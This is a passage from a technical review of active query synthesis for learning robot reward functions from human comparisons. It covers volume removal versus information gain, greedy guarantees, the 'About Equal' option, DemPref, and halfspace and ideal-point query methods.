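If the person picks A, the capped likelihood is 1 for the first weight vector and exp(−0.54s) for the second, so

V(A) = ½(1 − exp(−0.54s)).

By symmetry, V(B) is the same, and this is also the score.

| s | Likelihood of A at 22.5° | Likelihood of A at 67.5° | Volume removed |
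| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All three pairs are symmetric between the two weight vectors, but the score rises with s because the person's answer is more reliable when the trajectories differ more. The score approaches 0.5 as s grows, and increasing s from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.1. With the logistic function instead of the capped one, the score would be 0.5 for every s, even for two identical trajectories (s = 0). This flaw led Bıyık and colleagues to propose information gain instead.

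In a poorly chosen pair, A is 0.6 m/s faster and 4 m closer, and both weight vectors favour B. If the person picks A anyway, her answer removes 0.80 of the belief. If she picks B, as both weight vectors predict, her answer removes nothing, so the score is 0.

### Searching for the best pair

Bıyık and Sadigh search for the highest score with a quasi-Newton method. Newton's method uses the slope and its rate of change to estimate the distance to a peak. If the slope is 4 at one point and 3 one unit further on, it is falling by 1 per unit, so the peak should be about 3 units beyond the second point. With 38 numbers to choose, the exact calculation needs a 38 × 38 table of second derivatives. A quasi-Newton method estimates this table from the gradients it has already computed.

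Before the first question, the belief is uniform over the unit ball, so every plane through the origin divides it in half. By symmetry, the score of a pair then depends only on the length of ψ, and the best first pair is the one whose features differ most. This pair will often have controls at their limits, such as full acceleration in one trajectory and hard braking in the other. Measuring distance in feet instead of metres multiplies that part of ψ by 3.3 and can change which pair scores highest, so the features need sensible scaling beforehand.

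As the answers come in, the program has to balance a large difference in features against an even split of the remaining belief. It may not find the best balance, because the score can have many peaks as a function of the controls, even though the logarithm of the belief has a single peak as a function of the weights. For example, the robot's car can stay far from a slower car by passing it on the left or on the right. Driving through the middle causes a collision, so a search that starts on the left will probably end there, even if a trajectory on the right would make a better question.

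The capped likelihood can also leave the search with no gradient to follow. If all the sampled weight vectors favour B, answer B removes nothing, and a slightly different pair usually doesn't change that, so the score and its gradient are both 0. This isn't a problem for the opening question, since about half of the samples fall on each side of any plane. Once the belief has narrowed, though, many pairs have all the samples on the same side. The usual remedy is to run the search from several random starting pairs and keep the best result, which takes more computing time.

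### What choosing one question at a time guarantees

The program chooses each question greedily, as if it were the last. It might do better by asking a less useful question now to prepare for a very useful one later, but finding the best adaptive sequence is NP-hard in general, as Bıyık and colleagues note, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. The greedy approach still has a guarantee, which depends on a property called submodularity.

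Submodularity means diminishing returns. In Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, the standard example is a set of sensors that each cover part of an area. A new sensor adds less coverage when many are already in place. Formally, if f(S) is the value of a set S, then

f(S ∪ {q}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {q}) − f(T)

whenever T contains everything in S and possibly more. Golovin and Krause extend the idea to choices that depend on earlier results, such as whether the sensors placed so far are working. Their condition is that the expected benefit of an item never grows as more results come in.

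Volume removal has diminishing returns because an answer can only remove belief that earlier answers have left. In the example with two weight vectors, the pair with s = 3 is certain to remove 0.40 the first time. If the person picks A, 0.50 of the belief is left at 22.5 degrees and 0.10 at 67.5 degrees, before rescaling. If the program asks the same question again and she gives the same answer, that answer removes only another 0.08.

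Golovin and Krause prove that when the returns diminish in this way and no item does harm on average, ℓ greedy choices achieve at least a share

1 − exp(−ℓ/k)

of what the best possible strategy achieves with k choices. Setting this share to 1 − ε and solving for ℓ gives ℓ = k ln(1/ε). Bıyık and Sadigh credit the 2017 paper with proving the same bound for volume removal: after ln(1/ε) times as many questions, the greedy program has removed at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy. If the best strategy asks 10 questions, the greedy program is sure to remove 63% as much with 10 questions, 90% with about 23 and 99% with about 46.

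The bound assumes that the program always finds the best pair, that the samples represent the belief exactly, and that the person's answers follow the assumed model. It also does not account for the difference between the capped and the logistic likelihood. Most of these assumptions are false in practice.

Sampling error is probably the smallest problem, since an error of about 0.016 is small beside a score of 0.4, and the search is more worrying. Golovin and Krause show that the guarantee still holds with an imperfect search if every choice achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best available score. If the search always found a pair at least half as good as the best one, the program would need twice as many questions, or about 46 instead of 23 for the 90% level. But when the score has many peaks, nobody knows the best available score, so nobody can check the fraction. If the search gets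 stuck at a score of 0, it doesn't achieve any positive fraction of the best score, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Even with a perfect search, the guarantee is weak, because the best strategy soon removes almost all of the volume. In the car example without noise, five questions that each halve the range remove 97% of it and leave 2.8 degrees. The bound guarantees only that 12 greedy questions will remove at least 88%, which could leave almost 11 degrees. The greedy program does much better than that here, because halving the range is also the greedy choice, so it matches the best strategy at every question.

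Volume is even less closely tied to accuracy when answers are noisy. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the belief before rescaling, so we can't infer much from it about how well the program learns. The program uses the rescaled belief, which may change very little even when a lot of volume is removed. The bound gives us a reason to think that choosing one question at a time is not a terrible idea, but we can't use it to predict how many questions a real person will have to answer.

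### Results in simulation and with people

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on autonomous driving. It converged to the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively and methods that did not synthesise them. The second comparison is the important one for query synthesis, because choosing questions carefully was already known to beat asking at random. However, this comparison covers only one domain.

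They also ran a user study. Bıyık and Sadigh later had ten people answer 150 driving questions each and found that the participants' preferences were very similar, which they describe as consistent with the 2017 results. This makes driving a fairly easy test, because if nearly everyone wants the same thing, a program can produce acceptable driving without learning much about the individual.

Bıyık and Sadigh also tested the method on simulated users in six systems, with mixed results. In an artificial system where the features were equal to the controls, so that the search involved no dynamics, the method needed fewer questions than random querying and all four of their faster methods, which pick several questions at a time from a sampled pool. But it did poorly on two other tasks, one where a spacecraft lands on a pad and one where a robot tosses an object into a basket. They suspect that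 the search settled on poor pairs. Bıyık later suggested that flaws in the volume removal score itself might also be a cause.

The method did best where the search was easiest, which fits the first explanation. But the simulated user made mistakes only in the artificial system, so the tasks aren't directly comparable, and the experiments don't separate the effects of a bad search from those of a bad score.

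Bıyık's DemPref method uses demonstrations to form the initial belief, then asks comparison questions chosen by volume removal. With simulated users, one demonstration and 10 constructed comparisons achieved the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in the spacecraft task and 20 in a task where an arm reaches for a goal. Many of the early questions in volume removal seem to establish roughly what the person wants, which even a mediocre demonstration can show.

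Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons that the program constructed by volume removal. Bıyık chose these numbers so that both systems would do about equally well with a simulated user. But the real participants thought the arm trained with comparisons did the task better, and they would rather use that system again. Both differences were statistically significant. The arm trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal.

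This shows that people can answer constructed questions well enough for a robot to learn from them, but not that constructing questions was better than picking them from a list. Testing that would require both systems to use comparisons. Participants also didn't find the system with comparisons significantly easier to use. Several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each question, and one found the comparison questions hard to understand.

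## Information gain: questions that are informative and answerable

People may find constructed questions difficult partly because of the score used to select them. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a pair showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible volume removal score, and they choose questions by information gain instead. Their theorem does not apply to the capped likelihood in the original algorithm, which weakens their criticism of volume removal, but information gain has other advantages.

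### Why two identical trajectories get the top score

Bıyık and colleagues use the averaged version of volume removal, which for two answers is 2P(1 − P). Here P is the logistic likelihood of answer A, averaged over the weight vectors that the program has sampled from its belief. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when P = 0.5. If the program shows the same trajectory twice, then ψ = 0 and every weight vector gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The pair therefore gets the maximum score, even though the answer gives no information about the weights.

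This happens because the score depends only on the average probabilities. An average of 0.5 can mean that every candidate weight vector gives A and B equal probability, or that half of them strongly predict A and the other half B. In the earlier example with four candidate angles, the pair with differences of 4 m/s and 4 m was far more informative than the pair with differences of 1 m/s and 1 m. Both pairs have an average of 0.5, so volume removal gives them the same score as a pair of identical trajectories.

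The identical pair ties with every pair that splits the predictions evenly. The 2019 paper calls it "the" global solution, which Bıyık and colleagues changed to "a" global solution in their later journal article. The confusion may come from the proof, which squares the probabilities for each weight vector before averaging them. Under that formula, pairs with even odds under every weight vector would score higher than all others. The objective that the program computes from its samples averages the probabilities first, which produces the tie.

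In practice, the wrong pair tends to score higher. A pair of identical trajectories has an average of exactly 0.5 under any belief, while a clear pair averages 0.5 only if the belief is split exactly in half. Suppose 55% of the belief assigns probability 0.95 to A, and the rest assigns it 0.05. The average is then 0.545 and the score is 0.496, slightly less than for two identical trajectories.

### The theorem and the capped likelihood

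The derivation assumes that the likelihoods of the two answers add up to 1, but the capped likelihoods in Sadigh's algorithm do not. When the trajectories are identical, both likelihoods are 1, so neither answer removes any of the belief. The identical pair then gets the lowest possible score instead of the highest.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a different explanation for why volume removal had worked well in earlier studies. They say the score has many local optima, so the search usually stops at another pair before it finds the useless optimum, a pair of identical trajectories. That may be true of the logistic version. A simpler explanation for the capped version is that the identical pair was never an optimum.

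The earlier papers present the cap as an approximation to the logistic function. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), for example, gives the logistic model, then the capped approximation, then the worst-case score. The theorem shows that replacing the approximation with the exact model would break the method.

### The robot's uncertainty and the person's

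Information gain is the entropy of the weights before the answer minus the expected entropy after it:

gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)].

Bayes' rule gives a more useful form. It says that

P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer),

so it makes no difference whether we measure how much the answer tells us about the weights or how much the weights tell us about the answer. Taking logarithms and averaging over both gives

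gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

Here H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The other term is the person's own uncertainty, which is the entropy of her answer given her weights, averaged over the robot's belief about those weights. A pair scores well when the robot cannot predict the answer but the person would have little doubt about it, whatever her weights are. The earlier merging question, 24.9 or 25.1 mph, scores close to 0 because she would be as unsure as the robot.

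The table compares four trajectory pairs, assuming two equally likely weight vectors, w₁ and w₂. The volume removed is the smaller of the volumes that the two answers would remove, as in the original algorithm.

| Pair | P(A) under w₁ | P(A) under w₂ | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed, logistic | Volume removed, capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
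| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Barely different | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Clear only under w₁ | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

Logistic volume removal can't distinguish the first three pairs. The capped version ranks those three correctly but scores the last pair too low. A person with weights w₁ would almost certainly pick A and a person with w₂ would be indifferent, so answer B would be strong evidence for w₂. The pair's information gain is 0.30 bits, but its capped score is 0 because answer A has a likelihood of 1 under both weight vectors and so removes no volume. A pair that is nearly impossible to answer scores higher, at 0.09. The cap therefore avoids identical pairs but can still rank a hard question above a much more useful one.

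With M sampled weight vectors, the program estimates the gain as

(1/M) Σ Σ p(answer | w_m) log₂( p(answer | w_m) / P(answer) ),

where the sums run over the two answers and the M samples, and P(answer) is the average of p(answer | w_m) over the samples. The work grows with the number of samples and answers at the same rate as for volume removal. The search over controls can stay the same too, since only the score at the end of the calculation changes.

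The search may even get easier, because information gain can still have a gradient where the capped score is flat. Suppose two weight vectors both give B the higher reward, with reward differences of −3 and −1. The predicted probabilities of choosing A are then 0.05 and 0.27, and the information gain is 0.07 bits. This gain changes as the controls change, so the search can follow its gradient. If the two trajectories are identical, the gain is at its minimum and the gradient is 0, so the search has to start from two different control sequences. Information gain can still have many peaks, for the same reasons as volume removal.

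The response model affects how easy the selected questions are to answer. In the barely different pair, the reward differences are 0.2 and −0.2. A program that assumed a rationality coefficient of β = 10 instead of 1 would multiply these differences by ten and predict A with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. It would then calculate an information gain of 0.47 bits for a question that actually provides 0.007. Bıyık and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and suggest fitting the model to each user. Information gain also treats every bit about the weights as equally valuable, whether or not it would change what the robot does.

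### An "About Equal" answer

Forcing a choice between two similar trajectories produces a nearly random answer. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also tested questions with a third answer, "About Equal". Their model has a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B)

The three probabilities add up to 1, and setting δ = 0 recovers the logistic model. With δ = 1, the value in their experiments, a person who sees two equally good trajectories answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If A is better by 1, she picks A 50% of the time and answers "About Equal" 38% of the time. If A is better by 3, she picks A 88% of the time and answers "About Equal" 10% of the time.

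The third answer, "About Equal", is also informative because it suggests that w·ψ is close to 0. It favours weights in a band around the plane w·ψ = 0, whereas choosing one of the trajectories favours weights on one side of that plane.

Bıyık and colleagues point out that this option stops the identical pair from being the best question under volume removal. But the margin is small at δ = 1, where an identical pair still scores 0.64 and the maximum with three answers is 0.67. With δ = 0.69, all three answers to an identical pair would be equally likely, so it would reach the maximum again. The information gain of an identical pair is 0 for any δ.

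In simulation, the "About Equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues compared a program that used the "About Equal" answers with one that discarded them. Using them helped in three of the four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth, so part of the benefit comes from the answer itself. They also simulated 100 users with a program that was not given each user's δ and had to learn it along with the weights. This program learned more slowly than one that was given δ, but faster than one that forced users to choose.

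### What greedy information gain guarantees

The program still chooses questions greedily, and the 2019 paper claims the same guarantee as for volume removal, except that it applies to the information gathered rather than the volume removed. The theorem assumes a finite set of questions, so it covers picking pairs from a pool but not constructing them. It also does not account for sampling errors.

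A more serious problem is that the proof relies on ordinary submodularity, which concerns questions fixed in advance. If all the questions were chosen before any were answered, each extra question would add less information to a longer list. But this program uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and a surprising answer can make another question more valuable.

Suppose 90% of the belief is on w₁ and 10% on w₂. A question that separates them without error has an information gain of 0.47 bits. Now suppose the program first asks a noisier question, which a person with w₁ answers A 90% of the time and a person with w₂ answers B 90% of the time. If the answer is B, the belief becomes 50:50, and the information gain of the errorless question rises to 1 bit. Adaptive submodularity, the condition in Golovin and Krause's theorem, rules out this kind of increase. The later journal article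 drops the guarantee because information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) had already shown, in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, that a greedy program can do very badly when answers are noisy. Their counterexample is abstract, but it can be restated in terms of trajectory comparisons. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate reward functions and ten comparisons that would identify the right one, each halving the candidates. Suppose also that half of all users have misread the instructions and always click on the trajectory they like less. Until the program knows which kind of user it has, no single answer to these comparisons gives it any information about the user's reward function.

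A check question, such as a comparison in which one trajectory ends in a crash that nobody wants, would show whether she has understood the instructions. But her answer wouldn't help identify which of the 1,024 reward functions is hers, so the question's information gain about the reward is 0. Suppose the program can also ask, in a form that nobody misreads, whether a particular candidate is the right one. These questions have a small positive gain, so the greedy program asks about the candidates one by one and needs about 512 questions on average, while a program that starts with the check question needs 11.

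This example rules out a general guarantee for noisy, adaptive questions, but it does not prove that information gain fails under the logistic model. That model assumes that errors are independent once we know the weights, whereas here the same misunderstanding corrupts every answer. If the program also treated the misunderstanding as an unknown and measured information about both it and the weights, the check question would be worth a full bit. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) similarly notes that a greedy policy using another score that is not adaptive submodular can do arbitrarily badly when questions are worth much more together than separately.

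Golovin and colleagues give a score for choosing questions that comes with a guarantee. The score adds up the probabilities of the pairs of hypotheses that an answer separates, including only pairs that would lead to different decisions. Greedily choosing questions by this score takes, on average, at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the smallest probability of any combination of hypothesis and noise outcome. That factor is about 15 even with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and no noise, and it grows without limit as the number of hypotheses increases, so the guarantee is of little use for continuous weights.

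### When to stop asking

Unlike volume removal, information gain offers a way to decide when further questions aren't worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues propose assigning each question a cost and stopping when no question's expected information gain exceeds its cost. Both are measured in bits, so someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

They prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof compares stopping only with asking a list of questions fixed in advance. An adaptive program can sometimes do better by continuing. In the 90:10 example, let the errorless question cost 0.5 bits and the noisier one 0.25. They are worth 0.47 and 0.21 bits, so the program stops. Suppose it instead asked the noisier question, and then asked the errorless one only if the answer was B, which happens 18% of the time. The noisier question would lose 0.04 bits on average.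 The follow-up, worth 1 bit at a cost of 0.5, would add 0.09 on average, for a net gain of 0.05 bits.

So the rule is a sensible heuristic, but it can stop too early. Constructing the pairs adds a second way for this to happen. The rule depends on finding the best available question, and a search stuck at a poor local maximum may miss a question that was worth asking.

In their main test, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others, since people may find these easier to interpret. The cost also includes a constant, which they tuned on 100 simulated users so that questioning would end once the alignment score levelled off. On 100 new simulated users, the rule ended questioning with a near-optimal total of information minus cost in all four tasks. A cost that was the same for every question gave similar results. Nobody can track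 the alignment score with real users, so the constant has to be tuned on simulated users who resemble them.

### Results in simulation and with people

The earliest relevant experiment, by Golovin and colleagues, predates the robotics work. It tested which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between lotteries. Their program showed two lotteries and asked which one the person preferred. They simulated 1,000 people whose answers followed the logistic model, with the parameters of each theory fixed.

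One of Golovin and colleagues' baselines, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, which means maximising H(answer) and ignoring the person's own uncertainty. When a question has two possible answers, this selects the same questions as logistic volume removal, because both scores are highest when the predicted probability of each answer is 0.5. Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than asking at random, while information gain did better than random. Golovin and colleagues' own method did better still, except when the parameters of the theories were also unknown, in which case information gain did marginally better.

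Bıyık and colleagues found the same pattern in robotics, using four simulated tasks: an artificial linear system, driving, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 true reward vectors at random and simulated the answers. Information gain reached a higher alignment score with fewer questions than volume removal in all four tasks, with and without the "About Equal" option. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on the early questions.

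This experiment provides limited evidence about query synthesis for two reasons. To save time, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs from random controls, and both methods picked their questions from that pool. The baseline also appears to be the uncapped version of volume removal, since the paper uses the logistic model and treats a pair of identical trajectories as the baseline's optimum. If so, the results show that information gain beats a score with a known flaw, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with Sadigh's original algorithm.

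In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues repeat the simulations, optimising over the continuous controls instead of picking pairs from a sampled pool. They do this for every task except Fetch, where the search would have taken too long. Information gain again beat volume removal in all three tasks, and the "About Equal" option again helped. This is direct evidence that information gain works as a score for constructing pairs, though only with simulated users who follow the assumed response model exactly. Bıyık and colleagues don't say in the appendix whether constructing pairs worked better than picking them.

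The user studies also chose their questions from generated trajectory pairs. Fifteen people answered questions about driving and tossing in simulation, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. They first ranked the features, which were described in plain language, to help keep their preferences consistent.

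After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. They found the information gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish, and in driving and tossing it produced significantly more of these than information gain did.

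At the end of the study, participants in the two simulated tasks watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward function, and they significantly preferred the one learned from information gain questions. This result matters more than the ease ratings, because easy questions would be of little use if the robot learned less from them. The comparison excluded Fetch because optimising its trajectories took too long.

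The journal article cites later research which found that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot doesn't understand what it has already learned. This seems plausible, since a robot that keeps showing trajectories with obvious differences may look as if it has ignored earlier answers.

### Starting from demonstrations

DemPref, which Palan and colleagues developed, skips some of the early comparisons by starting from demonstrations. Its starting belief is

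b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D w·Σφ(demonstration)),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and w stays within the unit ball. The coefficient β_D says how far to trust them. Suppose a driver demonstrates an average speed of 25 m/s and a smallest distance of 10 m. The belief about her angle t is then highest at 22 degrees, where the weights point in the same direction as those two numbers. With β_D = 0.02, the value in most of the experiments, 22 degrees is only 1.4 times as likely as 90 degrees, so a few comparisons can easily override the demonstration.

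The formula is rough because it leaves out what else the person could have done, which should also affect the probability of choosing a particular demonstration. If every possible trajectory on that road had a speed of about 25 m/s, her demonstration would provide no information about how much she values speed, but it would still count as evidence under the formula.

The journal article combines DemPref with information gain. Bıyık and colleagues also give a proof that asking for the demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking for them last. A demonstration contributes the same information whenever it arrives, but the program can choose better comparisons after receiving one. The argument is sound for a single comparison, but for a longer series it assumes that greedy choices beat any other sequence, which is not guaranteed.

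In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave the program one demonstration and 15 comparisons with an "About Equal" option, and ran each condition 100 times. Alignment was consistently higher with the demonstration first, which supports the theorem, but the differences were small. Leaving out the demonstration made a much bigger difference, especially after only a few questions. The demonstration was the best of the generated trajectories for the simulated user, so it was better than most people could manage.

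More demonstrations do not always help. When Palan and colleagues increased the number from one to three, DemPref learned faster in the driving and spacecraft tasks, although in driving the advantage disappeared after about 10 comparisons. In the Fetch task, three demonstrations were worse than one, but still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, because good ones are harder to produce for the Fetch arm, and several poor ones concentrate the belief about the reward in the wrong place. They recommend using one demonstration.

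They also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question. The person ranks it against two constructed trajectories, and her favorite takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This guarantees at least one reasonably good option, even when the search produces two poor ones. It helped most when the demonstration was bad. In the spacecraft task with a poor demonstration, 10 of these questions achieved the same alignment as about 20 without the stored option. With a good demonstration, they matched about 15. These comparisons used volume removal, so they don't show how much a stored option would add to information gain.

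## Computing the ideal pair directly and matching it to available items

A search over controls improves a pair step by step, without first computing what the best pair would look like. If a program could show any two points in feature space, it could compute the best pair almost by formula, choosing two points whose comparison splits the belief about the reward through the middle, across its widest direction. This idea comes mainly from research on classifiers and recommenders, where dynamics don't limit which queries are possible.

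### Learning a dividing plane

If the reward is linear and the person makes no errors, an answer reveals only the sign of w·ψ. Learning w from such signs is the standard machine learning problem of learning a halfspace (everything on one side of a plane). The learner locates the plane by submitting points and being told which side each one is on. Here the points are feature differences and the plane passes through the origin.

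*Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) repeats an argument by Dasgupta that a learner that has to pick its points from a list may have to query all of them. If the list is n points on a circle, each point has a halfspace that contains it and none of the others, so finding every label can take n queries. A learner that constructs points can start far outside the circle, where the halfspace covers almost half of all directions. The boundaries of these halfspaces don't pass through the origin, so the argument doesn't apply to a linear reward with two features. It does apply with three, because a third coordinate that always equals 1 turns any line into a plane through the origin.

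*Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015) constructs query points for a learner that gets only correct answers. The weight directions that agree with every answer form a many-sided patch on a sphere, which is hard to measure and halve. The paper replaces this patch with the largest ellipsoid that agrees with every answer and has its centre μ on the sphere. Any ψ at right angles to μ cuts the ellipsoid exactly in half.

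Many values of ψ split the ellipsoid in half, but some of these cuts are more useful than others. Suppose the ellipsoid is 1 unit long and 0.1 wide. Ten cuts that each halve the width shrink its area by a factor of 1,024, but leave the weights uncertain by 1 unit along its length. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore use a principal component to find a long axis of the ellipsoid, and cut across that axis. Volume removal and information gain don't favor this cut when answers contain no errors, because every even split gets the same score.

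With 25 features and a target error of 0.0001, the method needed less than 3% as many questions as uncertainty sampling. Methods that pick from a pool also need a pool whose size grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε to reach an error of ε, much like the list of thresholds in the car example.

The ellipsoid method fails when answers can be wrong, because a single wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) assumes that each answer is wrong with a fixed probability ρ. Its method, dimension coupling, starts with two features and keeps a belief about the ratio of their weights. For each query, it constructs a ψ that splits this belief in half, then multiplies the half that the answer favours by 2(1 − ρ) and the other half by 2ρ (1.8 and 0.2 when ρ = 0.1). Once it has estimated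 the ratio, it merges the two features into one and repeats the process with another feature, so five features take four searches.

The number of questions grows as

d (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where d is the number of features, ε is the error in the estimated direction and δ is the probability of missing that target. No method can do better than d log(1/ε), apart from a constant factor. Strictly, the bound should also include a log d term, because errors add up over the d − 1 searches and each search has to be more accurate than the final answer. This makes little difference with five features.

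In simulations with ρ = 0.1, Chen and colleagues allowed 800 questions for 25 features and 1,800 for 50. Their method's error was about a hundredth of the error from random questions, uncertainty sampling, or a method that polls 20 classifiers.

Both halfspace methods would be hard to use on a robot. Dimension coupling needs pairs of trajectories that differ in two features, or combinations of features, and match exactly in everything else. A fixed ρ is also unrealistic for people, who make more mistakes the closer a question is to a tie.

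### Preferring a point to a direction

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, let the error rate depend on the pair. They also use the ideal-point model of preference, in which a person has a favourite point z in feature space and prefers items closer to it. If trajectory A has features p and trajectory B has features q, the probability that she picks A is the logistic function of

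k(‖z − q‖² − ‖z − p‖²),

where k says how reliable she is for this pair. Multiplying out the squares gives

k(2(p − q)·z − ‖p‖² + ‖q‖²).

She is indifferent between p and q when z lies on the plane that perpendicularly bisects the segment joining them. This plane can be anywhere, whereas with a linear reward it always passes through the origin.

The car's owner wants to merge at some speed between 20 and 30 mph. If speed is the only feature, a linear reward can represent only "faster is better" or "slower is better". Under the ideal-point model, her choice between 22 and 28 mph shows whether her favourite speed is above or below 25. The model could also represent the mini-golf players who preferred a target in the middle.

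The drawback is that this approach has no feature weights. Being 1 m/s away from the ideal speed matters as much as being 1 m away from the ideal distance, so the features must be scaled correctly beforehand. Canal and colleagues get their scale from people's judgements of which items are similar. A robot's designer would need another way to set the scale, but the trade-off between speed and distance is often what the robot is supposed to learn.

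### Where to cut, and how many answers it takes

Canal and colleagues prove a limit on what any method can achieve. If z starts out evenly spread over a cube with sides of length 1, then after i answers the expected squared error is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

The factor 2^(−2i/d) appears because each answer provides at most one bit, which has to be shared among d directions. It takes d more answers to halve the distance between the estimate and the truth. With 20 answers, the typical error can't be below 0.015 in four dimensions or 0.19 in ten.

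They then analyse a strategy called EPMV, short for "equiprobable, max-variance". It assumes that the program can place the cut anywhere. The cut makes both answers equally likely, which allows the answer to carry a full bit, and it lies across the direction in which the belief has the largest variance. This puts as much of the belief as possible far from the cut, where the person's answer is reliable. The expected number of questions is at most on the order of

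d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (ε k_min²).

Here ε is the target for the geometric mean of the belief's variance over the directions, and k_min is the lowest reliability of any pair the program shows. The first term matches the best possible rate. The second term comes from noise in the answers and disappears as they become perfectly reliable.

The ε appears in the denominator because answers yield less information as the belief narrows. Under the logistic model, a question with a small reward difference x yields about 0.18x² bits. If the belief becomes half as wide, x also halves for a pair of the same size, and the answer yields a quarter as much information. The quick halving during the early questions therefore doesn't last. The lower bound has no such term, but Canal and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that this is a weakness of their proof.

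The bound also limits the volume of the belief, not its error. A belief with variances of 1 and 0.0001 has the same volume as one with variances of 0.01 and 0.01, but its expected squared error is 50 times as large. Cutting across the widest direction makes such lopsided beliefs less likely, but the theorem does not rule them out.

MCMV ("mean-cut, max-variance") is a faster strategy that puts the cut through the mean of the belief. The cut isn't always even, but for very reliable answers it leaves at least 37% of the probability on each side, which guarantees about 0.95 bits of information. The program computes the mean and variances once per question instead of averaging over all its samples for every pair. With four features, 1,000 samples and a million candidate pairs, this takes about 250 times less computation than finding the information gain of each pair, ignoring constant factors.

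Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019), in *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, prove a similar result for a Gaussian belief. Every cut through the mean makes the two answers equally likely, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is always one bit. The best cut is therefore the one that minimizes the person's own uncertainty, which is the cut across the belief's widest direction. Their method, GaussSearch, draws one point from the belief, mirrors it across the cut to get the second, and shows the dataset items nearest to the two points.

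With a linear reward, the cut passes through the mean only if ψ is orthogonal to the mean weight vector. The program therefore has to find the widest direction among the directions orthogonal to it, much as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do.

Canal and colleagues tested their strategies on 10,000 foods, placed in a four-dimensional space using 958,479 similarity judgements. Over 80 simulated questions, both strategies did about as well as full information gain and clearly better than random questions, which in turn beat two older active methods that ignored noise when choosing pairs. The ranking held when the simulated users made a different kind of error from the one modelled in the method, including in a seven-dimensional version. But all the pairs came from the fixed set of foods, so the experiments test the two scores but not the construction of new items.

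### Pairs that are too close or too far apart

If k is the same for every pair, moving p and q further apart without moving the cut always makes the answer more reliable. The best question about merging speed would then be something like whether the person prefers 0 or 50 mph. Canal and colleagues consider two alternatives to a constant k. With normalised noise, the answer's reliability depends only on the position of the cut. With decaying noise, k falls exponentially with the distance between the items, and for any given cut the answer is most reliable when they are half a unit apart.

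Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, want the best separation to depend on where the person's ideal point is. Their method, Info-Synth, assumes that she misjudges her squared distance from each item, with a typical error proportional to that squared distance. Writing D_A = ‖z − p‖² and D_B = ‖z − q‖², the probability that she picks A is the logistic function (or a similar curve) of

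f = (D_B − D_A) / (σ₀ √(D_A² + D_B²)),

where σ₀ is the size of the relative error. The table gives the probability that an owner whose favourite speed is 26 mph picks the faster option. All three pairs have their cut at 25 mph, and the noise settings are chosen so that the models agree on the middle one (σ₀ = 0.5).

| Pair | Constant k | Normalised noise | Info-Synth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
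| 24 or 26 mph | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 15 or 35 mph | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

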